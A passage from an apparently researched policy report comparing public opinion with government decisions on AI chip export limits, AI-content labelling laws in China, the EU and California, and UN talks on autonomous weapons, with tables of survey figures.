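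The same bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, and General Motors and Toyota lobbied for it to keep Chinese competitors out. Nvidia wants to keep its Chinese customers. Congress has so far been willing to help the carmakers and hurt Nvidia, which suggests that hostility to China predicts its decisions better than the wishes of industry in general.

Executive discretion best explains American chip policy so far. The administration decided to allow sales of some older chips, although most voters wanted none sold, and it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed. Other countries' consent matters mainly for controls on chipmaking machines. Congress can order the administration to pressure the Netherlands and Japan, but it can't pass laws for them.

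### Labelling duties in three jurisdictions

Labelling laws have advanced furthest, but they differ in what people will see.

| | Start | Visible label | Hidden mark | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | September 2025 | Required on AI-generated content that could mislead people | Required in the metadata | Must check metadata and mark suspected AI content |
| **European Union** | August 2026 | Required on deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Required, in a form that software can detect | No labelling duty in the AI Act itself |
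| **California** | August 2026, and January 2027 for platforms | Generators must offer it as an option | Required | Must let users see a file's provenance data |

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act set rules for labeling AI-generated content. The California law covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and also requires them to provide a free tool for detecting their generators' output.

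Of the three laws, China's comes closest to the "clear labels" that most Americans favoured in the Verasight survey. In California, someone who makes a fake image can decline the visible label, and a viewer may have to look for the hidden data. A Californian who supports labels and hears about the state's labelling law could reasonably expect more than it provides.

China's labeling rules took effect first, and its government doesn't face competitive elections, so elections can't explain why China, Europe and California all adopted labels. Chinese officials have their own reasons to want to know where content comes from, including control over online speech. In Europe and California, public support probably made the laws easier to pass, but legislators could also choose labels because few people strongly object to them. A ban on harmful fakes would have started a much harder argument about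 free speech.

Industry had less to lose from labeling rules than from chip controls. Microsoft, Adobe and other companies had helped create the main standard for provenance data, so part of the law required what they were building anyway. Companies may have had more influence over the timing. California delayed its start date from January to August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market extra time to add machine-readable marks.

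Each of the three jurisdictions could act without another government's permission because each can regulate companies that serve its own market. This probably explains why policy on labels differs from policy on autonomous weapons better than any difference in public support does.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Most UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. They held a review conference in Geneva that was due to last five days but ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November 2026, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

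The members told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but they didn't agree to negotiate a treaty and put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026 (UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*).

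The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Israel also opposed binding ones. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which is 77% of the convention's members if all 98 belong to it.

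The convention decides by consensus, so one determined government can block the rest, even though a 77% majority would be enough in any parliament. The expert group has worked under the same rule, and its earlier mandate required it to "adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but its members could not agree on what to do next.

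Campaigners can point to larger numbers in other settings. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* concerns the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over objections. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign also counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. Supporting a resolution commits a government to little, because General Assembly resolutions on weapons aren't binding.

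There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the best explanation is that other states must agree to one. Even if American voters had persuaded their government to back negotiations, Russia could have refused. Russian voters have few ways to change their government's position, though a majority of them opposed autonomous weapons in earlier Ipsos polls.

That doesn't explain the American position, which the administration is free to choose. Most Americans want their country to work for a treaty, but most would also favour developing the weapons if other countries had done so first. Because opinion is so conditional and few people vote on the issue, a president can take either side with little political risk.

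Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the convention. The landmine treaty began that way, after talks under the same convention produced only a partial agreement. Public opinion would probably have more influence over such a process because willing governments could go ahead without the United States or Russia. But any resulting treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so it would do little to reassure Americans who worry about rivals' weapons.

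### Differences between officials and the public

Officials sometimes disagree with the public about AI, but a survey of local American officials suggests they don't object to regulation in general. Hatz and colleagues questioned 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

| "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
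| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The 2023 figure for all officials is higher than the 64% of voters who favoured regulation in Rasmussen's 2026 poll, but the questions differ. Rasmussen offered the free market as an alternative, which probably lowered support for regulation.

The survey is still useful for judging how much officials know, although it is more than three years old and these officials don't license chip exports or negotiate treaties. In it, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI in their job, and 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. Members of Congress have larger staffs and more expert advice, so they may feel better prepared.

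Officials from different parties held similar views of AI's risks and benefits but differed more on policy. Voters may be following their own party's politicians, so agreement between officials and the public doesn't show that officials listened to the public.

The larger disagreement may be about China. Jones describes competition with China as one of the main drivers of national AI policy and sees a disconnect with voters. But voters are split when asked to choose between slowing AI development and keeping up with other countries. Officials face that choice more often than voters do, so part of the apparent disconnect may come from survey questions that don't pose it.

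Officials may also misjudge what people want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in a 2018 study that American politicians, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were much more conservative than they were. The study didn't cover AI, but officials who mostly hear about chips or labels from lobbyists could easily make a similar mistake.

### Whether governments should follow majorities on technical rules

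Many decisions about AI that look technical are partly about values. An engineer can estimate how often a drone will hit the wrong target, but has no special authority on whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill, or on how much revenue American companies should give up to slow China's progress. If voters don't settle such questions, officials and lobbyists will, and most of the local officials in the survey felt poorly informed themselves.

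One objection is that people who have never thought about a rule can't give useful instructions. This is a serious problem for chip controls, where support depends heavily on the wording, but less so for labels and a weapons treaty, which large majorities still favoured after reading arguments against them.

A stronger argument for caution is that a majority can be right about a rule's aim but have no view on whether the rule will achieve it. Under the committee version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce could choose "periodic on-site audits" of the buyer instead of requiring exported chips to report their location. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a buyer could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The 60% of voters who supported the act knew nothing about audits, and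 they might be disappointed if it passed and smuggling continued.

Labels raise the same difficulty, because they didn't improve people's judgement in the survey that mixed true and false posts. A government that treats support for labels as proof that they work could spend years enforcing a rule with little benefit. Supporters who simply want to know whether a machine made a picture might not mind, but their aim calls for labels on all AI images, whereas a rule against deception could focus on the few that do harm.

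Ignoring majorities because they don't know the details would also be a mistake, since every law contains details that most voters haven't considered. A government could let public opinion guide its aims and how it weighs trade-offs, then test each policy's design before relying on it. It could test labels through experiments on real feeds, and chip controls by checking whether inspectors can find planted shipments.

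Delay also has risks. If a treaty on autonomous weapons waits until voters understand inspections, armies may already depend on the weapons and be unwilling to give them up. Policymakers need less certainty about public support when a rule is easy to reverse. The proposed ban on Blackwell exports, for example, would last 18 months. Congress could then judge the results, although some Chinese buyers would have found other suppliers by that point.

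The table compares the instruments on the points that matter most to a government deciding how much to rely on polls. The first word or phrase in each cell is a judgement, and the figures come from the surveys described earlier.

| | Limits on chip sales | Labels on AI content | Limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level of support** | Moderate to high: 37% to keep existing limits, 58% for a total ban on sales to China, 60% to 66% for the three bills | High: 62% to 84% | High for working towards a treaty: 73% in ten European countries, 74% in the US |
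| **Share unsure** | High: 21% to 34% | Moderate: 21% to 23%, including neutral answers | Moderate: 14% to 17% in international polls |
| **Sensitivity to wording** | High: depends on the buyer, the rule and the reasons given | Low on whether to label, higher on what to label | High: American opposition to developing the weapons fell from 48% to 32% when other countries had them first |
| **Party gap in the US** | Moderate: Republicans 9 to 18 points more supportive of the bills, but less supportive of limits in 2025 | Low: 2 points on deepfake labels | Low on a treaty (2 points) and on human control (none) |
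| **Dependence on other states** | Moderate: low for American chips, high for chipmaking machines | Low within a country's own market | Very high: any member of the UN convention can block a treaty there |
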